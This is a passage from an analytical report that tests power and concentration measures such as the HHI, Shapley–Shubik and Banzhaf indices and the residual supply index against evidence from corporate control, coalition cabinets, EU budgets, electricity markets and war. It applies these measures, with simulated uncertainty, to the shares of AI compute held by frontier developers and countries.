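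Both theories suggest that trust between powerful parties can be dangerous for everyone else. Wagner finds that a system may be less stable when states are better able to make binding agreements. If two states can't trust each other to divide a victim fairly, each has a reason to keep the victim independent. Similarly, a reliable agreement between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would remove the mutual suspicion that makes their majority unstable.

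*Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990) shows that a balance of power can keep every state secure in at least one imaginary world where agreements can't be enforced. Niou and Ordeshook compare this world to the frictionless planes of elementary physics.

*Balance of Power and System Stability* (Van Belle, 1998) tested four theoretical claims about the distribution of power and the number of states by having people compete, seven at a time, in an internet simulation of international politics. Running it online produced enough games for statistical analysis. Van Belle turned the claims into five hypotheses and compared the distributions of power that arose during play with the number of players who survived to the end. The hypotheses gave clear statistical results when tested individually, but the combined analysis produced an unexpected result.

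In a follow-up, *Regime change and system stability* (2000), Van Belle used a seven-player simulation to study changes of domestic regime, which the formal models leave out. These changes increased the threats to players' survival and significantly reduced the chance that the system would remain stable, although the design deliberately emphasised relations between states over domestic politics. If the same is true of AI, a new government or a boardroom coup could break up a coalition even if shares of compute stayed the same. The simulation is only moderate evidence for this, because its players risk far less than real states or companies do.

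### Proposals for alliances of states

Phillips-Robins and colleagues make the most detailed recent case for an alliance over compute in a Carnegie Endowment report. They argue that no democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone, and that a coalition of democracies should combine its sites, electricity generation, capital markets and supply chains. The members would speed up approval of each other's investments, coordinate industrial policy on materials such as critical minerals, and do joint research on AI safety and security.

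On current shares, such an alliance does not affect the power indices because one member already has a majority by itself. The United States scores 1 with or without allies, and every ally scores 0. The European Union hosted less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025.

A union of the weaker members would not soon change this. The European Commission's AI Gigafactories initiative, which would support large computing clusters across the EU, attracted 76 non-binding expressions of interest in June 2025, but a year later construction had not begun. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to have less computing power than one cluster Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

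The allies would matter if the American share fell below half. Suppose the United States had 45% of the compute, China 30%, America's allies 15% and the rest of the world 10%, with each group acting as one holder. The United States could form a majority with any one of the others, while the others could form a majority without it only if all three united. The Shapley–Shubik index would be ½ for the United States and ⅙ for each of the others, so the allies would have as much power as China despite having half as much compute.

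Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider the American lead fragile, mainly because connecting data centres to power takes so long. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million, or over 5% of its lifetime value. The United States and the United Arab Emirates are the two most attractive of the ten countries they studied, but a one-year delay would push the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Becoming less attractive would affect new construction first, so a 75% share would take time to erode.

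An alliance that pooled its chips would face the problem Acemoglu and colleagues describe. In the example with 45% and 15%, the United States would have three-quarters of the joint stock and could exclude its partners whenever it liked. With today's shares, it would have about 94% of a joint stock with the EU. To avoid exclusion, the allies would have to rely on treaties, American goodwill or something other than compute.

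The Carnegie proposal has an advantage here, because most of what it would pool stays under each member's control. A country can stop approving data centres or exporting equipment even if it owns hardly any chips. Compute shares don't capture this leverage, but it can be modelled as a veto. If the United States could command AI compute only with the cooperation of one particular supplier country, each would have a Shapley–Shubik index of ½, even if the supplier had no compute. That is an upper limit on the supplier's power, because chips already running in America would keep working without the supplier's cooperation.

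## Checking the measures where control could be observed

Nobody has yet used AI compute to overpower everyone else, so we can't check which measure would have predicted it. In other fields, researchers can observe who gets their way. Shareholders put their people on company boards, parties divide up ministries, EU governments share out a budget, electricity generators raise prices, and states fight wars or win disputes. Researchers can test the Herfindahl index (HHI), power indices and plain shares against these outcomes, although none of these fields closely resembles AI.

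### The price of a vote

Some companies issue two classes of shares that have similar claims on profits but different numbers of votes. SpaceX did so when it went public in June 2026. According to *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026), Elon Musk owns about 42% of its cash-flow rights but controls more than 80% of the votes, because he and a small group of insiders hold shares with ten votes each. Dividing SpaceX's compute among its shareholders in proportion to their cash-flow rights would therefore greatly understate Musk's control over it.

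Investors usually pay more for shares with more votes. Economists call the difference the voting premium and often treat it as the market price of control. If power indices measure control, the premium should be higher where an extra vote is more likely to be pivotal.

Several early tests supported this. Kristian Rydqvist's Stockholm dissertation, *The pricing of shares with different voting power*, compared premiums with the theory of oceanic games, the version of the Shapley–Shubik index for a few large holders and countless small ones. It found that even very small shareholders had some power when rivals competed for control, but that a vote inside a large block was worth a different amount from a vote outside it. *The Value of the Voting Right* (Zingales, 1994) found a premium of 82% on the Milan stock exchange, and the premium varied with the ownership structure and the concentration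 of votes. *Shareholders' voting power and block transaction premia* (1996) found that the premiums on sales of whole blocks of shares in Italian listed companies correlated with the Shapley–Shubik indices of both the buyer and the seller.

The fit was looser in the United States. In *What Determines the Value of Corporate Votes?* (1995), Zingales used simple proxies for the chance that a vote would be pivotal in a control contest, and other proxies for the private benefits the winner could extract. Together, they explained at most 30% of the variation in the premium across companies and over time.

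*The value of corporate voting rights and control* (Nenova, 2003) compared the value of control in 661 companies across 18 countries. A table of Nenova's results in McGraw Hill's *Voting Rights* lists a premium of 36.4% for Mexico, 2.0% for the United States and −5.0% for Finland. Nenova attributed 68% of the variation between countries to the legal environment, including investor protection, takeover rules and what company charters allow. The same block of votes is worth much more where the law lets its holder exploit other shareholders. The laws that apply to a holder of AI compute may also matter more than a few percentage points of share.

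The voting premium is itself an unreliable benchmark, because estimates of it vary widely with the method. *The Voting Premium* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2026) reviewed 40 studies that estimated it in six ways. Comparing the prices of dual-class shares gave an average of 22.68%, while the fees for borrowing shares gave 0.02%. Estimates differed even within Italy, where Bigelli and Croci measured the value of a vote in three ways and got averages of 45.58%, 20.35% and 1.30%. At least 18 of the 40 studies found that some indicator of ownership mattered, but the Shapley value was only one of the indicators used, along with the sizes of the two largest holdings and the stake held by insiders.

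Levit and colleagues also doubt that the premium measures power. In their model, it reflects what one more vote is worth to a large shareholder, after allowing for the purchase's effect on the share price. A shareholder whose holding already settles the outcome has a great deal of power but gains nothing from another vote, so the premium is zero. For the same reason, the rent on an additional H100e would not show whether anyone already commanded AI compute.

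### Seats on company boards

Board seats are a more direct sign of control. Prigge (2007), in *The Performance of Measures of Shareholder Influence*, studied German listed companies from 1997 to 2000. Shareholders in these companies elect all or part of a supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Prigge counted how many members of the supervisory and management boards had ties to each of the two largest shareholders, then tested how well vote shares, Shapley–Shubik indices and Banzhaf indices explained those counts.

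No index did better than the plain share of votes for the largest shareholder. The indices improved on the vote share for the second largest, because they reflect the largest shareholder's strength, but simple adjustments to the vote share gave the same improvement. Choosing between the Shapley–Shubik and Banzhaf indices made little difference if small shareholders were handled the same way in both.

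The most important result for AI is that when Prigge left out the companies with a majority shareholder, every measure failed to explain who had people on the boards, including the plain vote share. The measures' apparent success came from the easy cases, where one shareholder has more than half of the votes. No company has a majority of the world's AI compute, so the German companies without a majority shareholder are the relevant comparison. Among countries, the United States does have a majority, but recognising that doesn't require a power index.

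Earlier tests used less direct signs of control and gave mixed results. Prigge's review includes these:

| Companies | Outcome used as a sign of control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British | Total return to shareholders | Banzhaf better than the squared vote share |
| Spanish | Corporate success | No notable difference between vote share, Shapley and Banzhaf |
| German | Market value relative to book value | Vote share and Shapley equally good, Banzhaf worse |
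| British | Turnover of executive directors | Shapley slightly better than vote share |
| Several European countries | Signs that the largest shareholder exploits the others | Shapley better than vote share |

The British study of shareholder returns by Yves Crama and co-authors comes closest to directly comparing a power index with the HHI. The power index performed better than the largest holder's squared share, which is that holder's contribution to the HHI. But returns are a questionable sign of control, as Prigge points out. Economists disagree about whether a powerful shareholder raises a company's value by supervising its managers or lowers it by taking benefits for itself.

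Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Adams and Ferreira (2007) warn in *One Share, One Vote* that companies choose their ownership structures, so a link between ownership and performance may reflect whatever led to that choice. A study of compute shares would have the same problem, because developers that succeed for other reasons can afford more chips.

German law required shareholders to disclose holdings of 5% or more, so researchers had to make an assumption about everyone else. If they treat the unknown shareholders as powerless and require a majority of only the known votes, a company's only known holder, with 5%, has a Banzhaf index of 1, which is absurd. If the unknown votes instead belong to holders of 1% each, the index is 0.054. In related work on German boards, Sven Kehren found that the Banzhaf index with powerless small holders was the worst of four measures for the largest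 shareholder. Google's Banzhaf score of 0.50, calculated earlier by treating small chip owners as an ocean whose votes cancel out, depends on an equivalent assumption, so Kehren's result is another reason to prefer Google's Shapley–Shubik score of 0.29.

Dennis Leech reached the opposite conclusion about the two indices after examining 444 large British companies without a majority shareholder. He judged each index by seven criteria drawn from the literature on corporate control, one of which was that a shareholder with more than 30% should almost always score close to 1. The Banzhaf index met the criteria, while the Shapley–Shubik index usually gave the largest shareholder too little power. Prigge objects that such criteria are subjective. The criteria also reflect the passivity of small shareholders, who often don't vote. The smaller owners of AI compute are companies with lawyers, lobbyists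 and businesses to protect, so Google could not count on them to stay out of a struggle for control.

Many researchers use the indices without testing them. For example, *Corporate Control around the World* (Aminadav and Papaioannou, 2016) applied the Shapley–Shubik index to more than 40,000 listed companies in 127 countries to trace who ultimately controlled them. Such work shows that the method is practical at a large scale but assumes that the index identifies control correctly.

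### Ministries in coalition governments

Parties that form a coalition government have to divide up the ministries. In 1961 the sociologist William Gamson proposed that the members of any coalition expect to share its gains in proportion to the resources each contributes. A party with 30% of the coalition's seats would then get about 30% of the ministries. Political scientists call this Gamson's law.

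Gamson's law predicts that coalition partners divide ministries in proportion to their seats, while bargaining theory suggests that they divide them according to bargaining power. Suppose two parties have 45 seats each in a parliament of 100, and a third has 10. Any two of them have a majority, so all three have equal bargaining power. If a party with 45 seats governs with the party with 10, Gamson's law gives the smaller partner 18% of the ministries, while bargaining theory gives it half.

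The evidence for Gamson's law is unusually strong. Eric Browne and Mark Franklin tested it in 1973 on the postwar governments of 13 parliamentary democracies. Seat shares accounted for about 85% of the variation in shares of ministries, and the relationship was almost one to one. Small parties tended to get slightly more than a proportional share.

A possible objection is that a finance ministry is worth more than a ministry of sport. Paul Warwick and James Druckman addressed this in *The Portfolio Allocation Paradox* (2006) by asking experts to rate the importance of ministries in 14 West European countries and weighting each party's posts by those ratings. Seat shares still predicted the weighted posts closely, and bargaining power explained much less. Warwick and Druckman call this a paradox because the leading bargaining theories do not adequately explain why a party in a strong position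 would settle for a proportional share.

Stephen Ansolabehere and co-authors disagreed in *Voting Weights and Formateur Advantages* (2005), a study of coalition governments from 1946 to 2001. They replaced seats with voting weights, the smallest whole numbers that produce the same winning coalitions. In the example with 45, 45 and 10 seats, every party has a weight of 1. They found that the party that formed the government got a large bonus and its partners got posts roughly in proportion to their voting weights. But Michael Laver, Scott de Marchi and Hande Mutlu reported in 2011 that the data showed no robust bonus for the party forming the government.

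Data of this kind may be unable to settle the dispute. Guillaume Fréchette, John Kagel and Massimo Morelli had volunteers bargain in a laboratory under the rules of two different theories, then analysed the results with the regressions that researchers use on real cabinets. The regressions could not reliably show which rules had produced the data.

For the five frontier developers, the voting weights are 2 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 1 each for Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, with 4 needed for a majority. If OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI formed a coalition, the two approaches would divide its gains as follows:

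| Member | Gamson's law, by compute | By voting weight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 49% | 50% |
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% |
| SpaceXAI | 17% | 25% |

The cabinet evidence mostly favours the division by compute. It also supports the assumption, in Acemoglu and colleagues' model of coalitions that turn on their members, that the winners divide the prize in proportion to their strength. But cabinet posts show only how partners share the gains once they have agreed to govern together, not who could have shut out whom. Parties also have a reason to follow a simple and fair-looking rule because they expect to face the same partners after the next election, whereas a coalition that gained a decisive advantage might never need its weaker members again.

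### The European Union's budget

The best-known result in favour of power indices comes from the EU. In *What Determines EU Decision Making?* (2004), Heikki Kauppi and Mika Widgrén asked why some member states receive more from the EU budget than others. The official explanation is that they have greater need, since most of the money supports farmers and poorer regions. The alternative is that governments use their Council votes to obtain money for their own countries. Kauppi and Widgrén estimated how much of the spending each explanation accounted for, using power indices to measure each country's voting influence.

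They attributed at least 60% of the spending to voting power and the rest to need. When they used indices that accounted for governments with similar preferences voting together, power explained as much as 90%. This improvement supports adjusting an index for how likely each coalition is, as the cohesion method does for AI developers.

This result need not contradict the research on cabinets, because Kauppi and Widgrén tested power against need, while the cabinet studies tested it against shares. When the EU had 15 members, their power and vote shares were almost the same. Germany had 10 of the 87 votes, or 11.5%, and a Shapley–Shubik index of about 11.7%. Luxembourg had 2 votes, or 2.3%, and an index of about 2.1%. Vote shares would therefore have explained the budget nearly as well as the power index did.

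Votes may not have caused the pattern of spending. Luxembourg, with about 0.1% of the EU's population, had far more votes per person than Germany. The governments that negotiated these generous voting rights for small states also negotiated the main spending programmes, so the same bargaining strength could have produced both.

### Indispensable suppliers of electricity

Electricity markets provide the clearest evidence against relying on the HHI. Electricity is expensive to store, and most customers don't cut their use when the wholesale price rises. A generating company with a modest market share can therefore demand a very high price if the others cannot meet demand without it. Regulators call such a company a pivotal supplier. The residual supply index measures how close a company is to this position:

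Residual supply index = (total capacity − the company's capacity) / demand

A residual supply index below 1 means that the company is indispensable. Suppose five companies have 20 gigawatts of capacity each, so the HHI is 2,000 whatever the demand. When demand is 70 gigawatts, each company's index is 80/70, or 1.14, and customers can do without any one of them. When demand rises to 90 gigawatts, the index falls to 0.89, and each of the five is indispensable.

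In *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market* (2002), Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak calculated that spending on wholesale electricity rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. They attributed 59% of the increase to market power, although no private generating company had as much as a fifth of the market.

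Anjali Sheffrin of California's grid operator compared the residual supply index with electricity prices in California. The markup of price over cost shrank as the index rose and more or less disappeared at about 1.2. Sheffrin proposed that the index should not fall below 1.1 for more than 5% of a year's hours. In 2004 the US energy regulator began screening electricity sellers with a pivotal supplier test and a market share test. For a European Commission inquiry, the consultancy London Economics compared the index with hourly prices in six European markets from 2003 to 2005 and generally found higher markups when the index was lower.

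David Newbery explains the difference in *Predicting Market Power in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2009). The standard formula, the HHI divided by the elasticity of demand, predicts an average markup of 200% of the price if the HHI is 0.2 and the elasticity is 0.1. That is impossible because it would require negative costs. The HHI gives implausible results in this market unless it is adjusted for contracts.

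The residual supply index has a simpler basis when there is one dominant company. If the small companies are already producing all they can, the dominant company must supply the remaining fraction of demand, 1 − RSI, where RSI is its residual supply index. Its most profitable markup is then (1 − RSI) divided by the elasticity of demand, so a lower index means a higher price. Newbery finds that the index works best in this case or, with a modification, for several companies of equal size. It is less reliable for a mix of large and medium-sized companies, and the table of AI chip owners looks like such a mix.

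Contracts also matter, because a generator that has already sold most of its output at a fixed price gains little from driving the price up. Bushnell, Erin Mansur and Celeste Saravia (2008), in *Vertical Arrangements, Market Structure, and Competition*, simulated three American markets and found that competitors' sizes predicted prices accurately only after allowing for such commitments. Google's contracts with its cloud customers limit it in a similar way.

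The pivotal supplier test doesn't transfer directly to the world's AI compute. If customers use every chip, demand equals capacity, and each owner's residual supply index is 1 minus its share of capacity. Google owns about 25% of the total, so its index would be 0.75. But even a company with a few thousand chips would have an index slightly below 1 and would wrongly count as indispensable. The test would be more useful for a particular renter. For example, an analyst could ask whether other cloud companies had enough free capacity to replace the chips Anthropic rents from Amazon if Amazon ended the contract.

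The electricity evidence supports the idea behind power indices, that what matters is whether others can manage without you, but it does not support the usual indices. In the example with five equal companies, each has a Shapley–Shubik index of 0.2 whether demand is 70 or 90 gigawatts. The absolute Banzhaf index falls from 4/16 to 1/16 as demand rises, even though each company has become more dangerous. James Coleman's index of the power to prevent action fits the evidence better. It divides the number of coalitions in which a holder is critical by the number of winning coalitions, and it rises from 4/6 to 1. Someone who fears that one owner could block everyone else by refusing to supply compute should calculate Coleman's index.

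### Concentration of power and war

Political scientists have tested a close relative of the HHI on states. In 1973 James Lee Ray and J. David Singer described an index of how concentrated power is in the international system:

CON = √[(HHI − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

Here n is the number of states. The index is 0 if all states have equal shares and 1 if one state has everything. With only two states, it equals the difference between their shares. It would be 0.17 for the five frontier developers and 0.78 for the earlier comparison of the large American chip owners (89%) with China (11%).

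The shares usually come from the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which averages a state's share of population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and military personnel. Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) compared the concentration of these capabilities among the major powers with the amount of war in five-year periods from 1820 to 1965. Higher concentration went with more war in the nineteenth century and less war in the twentieth.

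Edward Mansfield offered a possible explanation in *The Concentration of Capabilities and the Onset of War* (1992). He found that wars involving major powers were more frequent at intermediate levels of concentration than when power was very evenly spread or very concentrated. A straight line fitted to part of such a curve would slope up or down depending on which side of the peak the data covered. If Mansfield is right, no single threshold separates safe from dangerous levels of the HHI.

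War is also a poor sign of control. States may avoid war because they deter each other, or because one of them is so strong that the rest give in without a fight. People who worry about decisive advantage fear the second kind of peace, so Mansfield's finding that very concentrated systems are relatively peaceful would not reassure them.

There is also some evidence on the leader's gap. In *The War Ledger* (1980), A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler found that the strongest states fought each other for leadership only when they were roughly equal and one was overtaking the other, and even then only about half the time. For AI, this suggests paying attention when a rival is about to catch up, even though a shrinking leader ratio would otherwise seem reassuring.

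In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (2019), Robert Carroll and Brenton Kenkel tested whether the stronger side prevails in military disputes between states. They used the CINC to calculate each side's share of the two sides' combined capabilities, which would be its chance of winning in Tullock's formula with m = 1. This share was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcome. Carroll and Kenkel then used machine learning to find a better way of combining the CINC's six components, and the resulting score was about ten times as good at predicting outcomes. The raw data on resources therefore contained useful information that the simple ratio had mostly discarded.

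In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Kitchen (2026) argues that a single figure for national power makes little sense. Soldiers, money and diplomatic skill don't convert easily into one another, so any weights for adding them up are arbitrary. The statistics can also change when the country hasn't. In 2014, Nigeria's GDP rose by 89% overnight when Nigeria revised how it calculated the figure, and some formulas would therefore rate the country almost twice as powerful. Kitchen describes the historical record of aggregates like the CINC as mixed.

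Adding components into a single measure works better within one domain, if the components are similar and can replace each other. Kitchen finds that this approach has worked best for economic, financial and technological questions. AI compute meets the similarity condition fairly well, because the H100e puts different chips on one scale and much of the work can move from one chip to another. A table of compute shares is therefore more reliable than a table of national power, but it becomes less reliable when used to predict who would win a war or control a government.

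Kitchen also recommends deciding what counts as an advantage before choosing a statistic. Depending on the domain, what matters may be rank, the distance between the parties or the distance from the leader, and sometimes the leader takes everything. Kitchen suggests using war games and other simulations to find out whether an advantage would change behaviour, because decision-makers often know their own position but misjudge what they can do with it.

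### Where the fields agree and where they clash

Plain shares are hard to improve on. They did as well as any index for the largest shareholder in German companies, they predict cabinet posts closely, and they would have worked almost as well as power indices in the study of the EU budget. The HHI has a weaker record. It failed to detect the market power of electricity companies, a related measure of concentration among states has no consistent link with war, and the squared share did worse than a power index in the British study of shareholder returns.

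The fields disagree on whether power indices improve on plain shares. The Italian block sales and some of the company studies favour the indices, while most of the cabinet research does not. One reason is that shares and index values are often too similar for a test to separate them. The best test cases are those where the two differ widely, and *Ownership Structure in U.S. Corporations* (Rahnamaei, 2012) provides two. At Qwest, the founder had 45.7% of the shares and the next large holder had 6.2%, so the founder's Shapley value was 82.9%. At eLinear, two executives had 45% each and a third had 6%, so each had a value of one third. If the indices are right, Qwest's founder should have had far more control than either of the 45% holders at eLinear. A study that compared many such pairs would be more informative than one that used all companies.

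Choosing between Shapley–Shubik scores and compute shares matters less for chip owners than for developers, because the large owners' scores are close to their shares. Comparing Anthropic with SpaceXAI is a better test, because Anthropic has almost twice as much compute but the two have equal scores. If other companies consistently offered Anthropic better terms for joining an alliance than they offered SpaceXAI, even after allowing for differences in models and staff, that would count against the index.

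### What power indices leave out

Power indices are most often criticized for ignoring what the participants want. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 that researchers should stop applying them to the EU for this reason. Governments with similar views are more likely to vote together, and a government near the middle has more influence than its votes alone would give it. The indices also ignore procedure, such as the European Commission's right to decide which proposals governments vote on. Both objections apply to AI. Two developers that disagree about safety are unlikely allies, and a government that sets the terms of a treaty has influence beyond its share of compute.

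In *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the Banzhaf index's assumption that people vote as if they were tossing coins. Under that assumption, the chance that one vote decides an election with n voters is proportional to 1/√n, so a decisive vote should be ten times less likely in an electorate a hundred times as large. Using American and European election results, they found that the chance was closer to proportional to 1/n, which makes a decisive vote a hundred times less likely. Real elections are seldom as close as coin-tossing predicts, because events such as a recession move many voters in the same direction.

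For compute, this is further evidence against Banzhaf scores that depend on many small owners each deciding at random whether to join a coalition. The problem is less serious with only five developers, but there is still no reason to think that each would join with probability one half.

Max Albert objected more broadly in *The Voting Power Approach* (2003) that the indices are a branch of probability theory rather than a way of measuring anything in the world. Albert argued that they predict nothing without a theory of how people behave, and that the standard assumptions about behaviour are not seriously meant as one.

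Felsenthal and Machover, together with Leech and Christian List, replied the same year that the indices describe the power a set of rules gives each member before anyone knows what the members will want. A constitution may last for decades, while governments and their preferences change every few years, so people who design voting rules have good reason to set preferences aside. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler went further in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005), arguing that power is the ability to bring something about, whether or not one wants to, so an index that depended on preferences would measure something else. Kitchen draws a similar distinction between power and its successful use. The United States failed to achieve its aims against North Vietnam, but few people would conclude that it was the weaker of the two.

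This defence is convincing for the EU Council, where a treaty fixes the votes and the majority required. Election results can't refute a description of those rules, and neither can a vote in which a powerful government chooses not to use its influence. But the defence is much weaker for AI compute, where the analyst supplies the rules. No treaty gives Google 25% of the votes or makes half of the world's chips a winning total. A power index for compute therefore describes a hypothetical contest, and only evidence about how developers, owners and governments behave can show whether the real one would resemble it.

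## Comparing the measures and reporting them with their uncertainty

The table below compares the measures on five distributions of compute. The first is the December 2025 split among the five frontier developers. The next two are the invented distributions with almost the same Herfindahl index (HHI). In the last two, the leader has 60% and either four rivals have 10% each or one rival has 40%. The quota is more than half, and the power scores are those of the largest holder.

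| Measure | Five developers | 55% holder and eighteen small ones | 35, 35 and 30% | 60% leader, four rivals | 60% leader, one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 28% | 55% | 35% | 60% | 60% |
| HHI | 2,220 | 3,340 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 5,200 |
| Effective number from entropy | 4.7 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| Smallest majority coalition | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 0.30 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
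| Normalised Banzhaf index | 0.29 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Leader ratio | 1.10 | 5.5 | 1.0 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Dominance index | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

### Which measure suits which worry

In three of the distributions, one holder has more than half of the compute. The largest share shows this directly, that holder scores 1 on both power indices, and the smallest majority coalition has one member. The HHI doesn't distinguish the distribution with the 55% holder from the three-way split, and by entropy the distribution with the 55% holder is the most dispersed of the five. The dominance index is above one half in all three cases, as it must be when someone has a majority, but it can also be high when no one does. For example, a leader with 45% facing fifty-five rivals with 1% each would score 0.95.

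The most direct measure of a possible joint majority is the size of the smallest majority coalition. That size is two both among the developers and in the three-way split, even though any pair has a majority in the three-way split and only one of the ten pairs of developers does. The leader's power scores are also similar, at 0.30 for the developers and 0.33 for the three-way split. Only the other holders' scores show the difference: everyone has a third in the three-way split, while Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI have 0.13 each on the Shapley–Shubik index. It is therefore worth giving every holder's score, or simply listing the pairs that have a majority.

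A lead can widen without changing the power indices. If OpenAI's compute rose by 14% and the other developers' stayed the same, the leader ratio would rise from 1.10 to 1.26, the dominance index from 0.27 to 0.29 and the HHI by about 60 points, but neither power index would change. At a rise of about 15%, OpenAI's Banzhaf share would jump from 29% to 38%, because OpenAI and Anthropic would then have a majority together. The leader ratio is the better measure of a lead because it changes whenever the lead does.

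The last two columns repeat the earlier example of a merger among the leader's four rivals. The HHI and entropy show more concentration after the merger, while the leader ratio and the dominance index show a smaller lead. The power indices and the smallest majority coalition don't change.

### Why power scores jump

All the figures for the developers use median estimates, which could be far off. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.008 to 2.549 million H100e. If the true figure is at the top of that range and the other four medians are correct, Google DeepMind's Banzhaf share rises from 29% to 38%. Anthropic's also rises, from 14% to 23%, even though its share of the five developers' compute falls from 19% to 17%.

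Anthropic gains because it and Google DeepMind now have a majority together, with 3.739 million H100e against 3.354 million for the other three. They reach that majority once Google DeepMind passes 2.164 million, which raises the number of coalitions in which Anthropic is critical from four to six. The next table gives the Banzhaf shares across the whole interval.

| Google DeepMind's compute, millions of H100e | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta and SpaceXAI, each | HHI |
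|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 to 1.06 | 29% | 14% | 29% | 14% | about 2,220 to 2,210 |
| 1.06 to 1.32 | 38% | 23% | 23% | 8% | about 2,210 to 2,200 |
| 1.32 to 2.16 | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | about 2,200 to 2,330 |
| 2.16 to 2.55 | 23% | 38% | 23% | 8% | about 2,330 to 2,450 |

The power shares are constant within each row and jump between rows, while the HHI changes smoothly. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (Boratyn, Kirsch and colleagues, 2019) describes how, for any given quota, the possible sets of shares fall into regions where every set has the same winning coalitions and so the same power scores. If the quota is just over half and there are no exact ties, five holders have only seven possible patterns of power.

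The top of Google DeepMind's interval, 2.549 million H100e, is very close to another boundary. At that value, Google DeepMind and Meta together fall only 3,000 H100e short of outweighing the other three developers. If they crossed that line, Google DeepMind's Banzhaf share would rise to 50%, Meta's would rise from 8% to 17% and SpaceXAI's would fall to zero. Epoch AI's announcement of the estimates gives SpaceXAI 615,000 H100e, while its methodology gives 635,000. This difference of 20,000 doesn't change the power scores at the medians, but it is more than six times the 3,000 H100e gap.

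A small change in the quota can have a similar effect, and *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) notes that power indices are volatile when the quota changes. At the median estimates, OpenAI and Google DeepMind together have 54.3% of the five developers' compute. If the quota rises from just over half to 55%, the two can no longer meet it on their own, and Anthropic's Banzhaf share rises from 14% to 26%, the same as OpenAI's.

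The jumps are usually smaller in longer tables. In *Are weighted games sufficiently good for binary voting?*, Kurz (2020) counted the different sets of power scores that weighted voting can produce across all quotas. Five voters have only 53 possible sets of Shapley–Shubik scores, six have 536 and eight have more than 1.3 million. The jumps are therefore a bigger problem for the five developers than for a long list of chip owners.

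In a parliament, such a jump can reflect a real change, because a seat that changes who has a majority also changes the negotiations. In *The basic arithmetic of legislative decisions*, Laver and Benoit (2015) sorted party systems into five classes according to which coalitions could win. They found that many postwar European legislatures were so close to a boundary between classes that chance events in an election could easily have moved them across it. The classes also differed in how long parties took to form a government and how stable that government was. For AI compute, nothing in particular happens when Google DeepMind passes 2.164 million H100e, so a jump in its power score reflects the quota more than the company.

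### Simulating the uncertainty

Moving one estimate at a time shows where the boundaries are, but not how likely it is that the true figures lie on one side or the other. For that, an analyst can draw thousands of possible tables of shares and calculate the measures for each:

1. Choose a probability distribution for each holder's compute that matches the published median and interval.
2. Draw one value for every holder, using the same draw for any source of error that several holders share.
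3. Divide by the total to get shares, then calculate the HHI, the leader ratio, the power scores and the smallest majority coalition.
4. Repeat this about 10,000 times and count how often each coalition has a majority.

The first step uses Epoch AI's 90% intervals, which run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so the true value should lie outside them one time in ten. A lognormal distribution, which is skewed towards high values, fits Google DeepMind's interval well. Each draw is the median multiplied by e^(σz), where z is drawn at random from the standard normal distribution and σ is ln(upper limit/lower limit)/3.29, which is 0.28 for Google DeepMind.

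The same formula would fit OpenAI's interval less well because that interval extends further below the median than above it. Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, in which case the company had fewer chips. Running Epoch AI's published models would preserve such details.

Treating every possible division of compute as equally likely would be a mistake, because the estimates for the developers, though uncertain, are much more informative than that. Boratyn and colleagues make this assumption to study voting rules in general, since the people who design a rule may not know the future weights. With five holders, this assumption would give the largest holder 46% on average and a mean HHI of 3,333.

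A rough calculation that treats the five errors as independent gives these chances of a majority of the developers' compute:

| Pair | Chance of a majority |
|---|---|
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 75% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | about 30% |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | about 20% |

The chances add up to more than 100% because two pairs that share a member can both have a majority. In about a tenth of cases, no pair has a majority and three developers are needed. The smallest majority coalition therefore very probably has two members, but there is about a one in four chance that OpenAI and Google DeepMind together would not have a majority.

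The HHI and the leader ratio vary smoothly, so the 5th and 95th percentiles describe their spread well. Power scores take only a few values, so it is better to list each value with the fraction of draws that produced it. Averaging Anthropic's 14% and 23% would give about 19%, which is not its score in any of the seven patterns.

### Keeping linked errors together

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI's guess about how long chips take to install affects the estimates for several developers at once. At the slow end of its range, Google has about 20% fewer chips running than at the median, and Meta about 17% fewer. A longer delay also lowers the estimate for OpenAI, because fewer of its chips are then from Nvidia's newest generation. If installation was slow across the industry, all three estimates should fall together, and the companies' shares would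 change much less than their totals. Drawing a separate delay for each company would exaggerate the uncertainty about shares.

Other errors move developers' estimates in opposite directions. Chips that Google rents to Anthropic are not available to Google DeepMind. If Google rented out more than Epoch AI assumes, Google DeepMind's figure should fall, and Anthropic's might need to rise. Drawing the two figures independently would understate the uncertainty about the gap between them.

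Epoch AI allows for some links of this kind within a single developer's estimate. For example, it assumes a correlation of 0.5 between Google DeepMind's share of Google's cloud compute and its share of Google's internal compute. But it draws Google's Nvidia chips and TPUs independently, and acknowledges that one could argue for a correlation in either direction. An analyst who can't tell which direction is right should run the simulation once with a positive correlation and once with a negative one.

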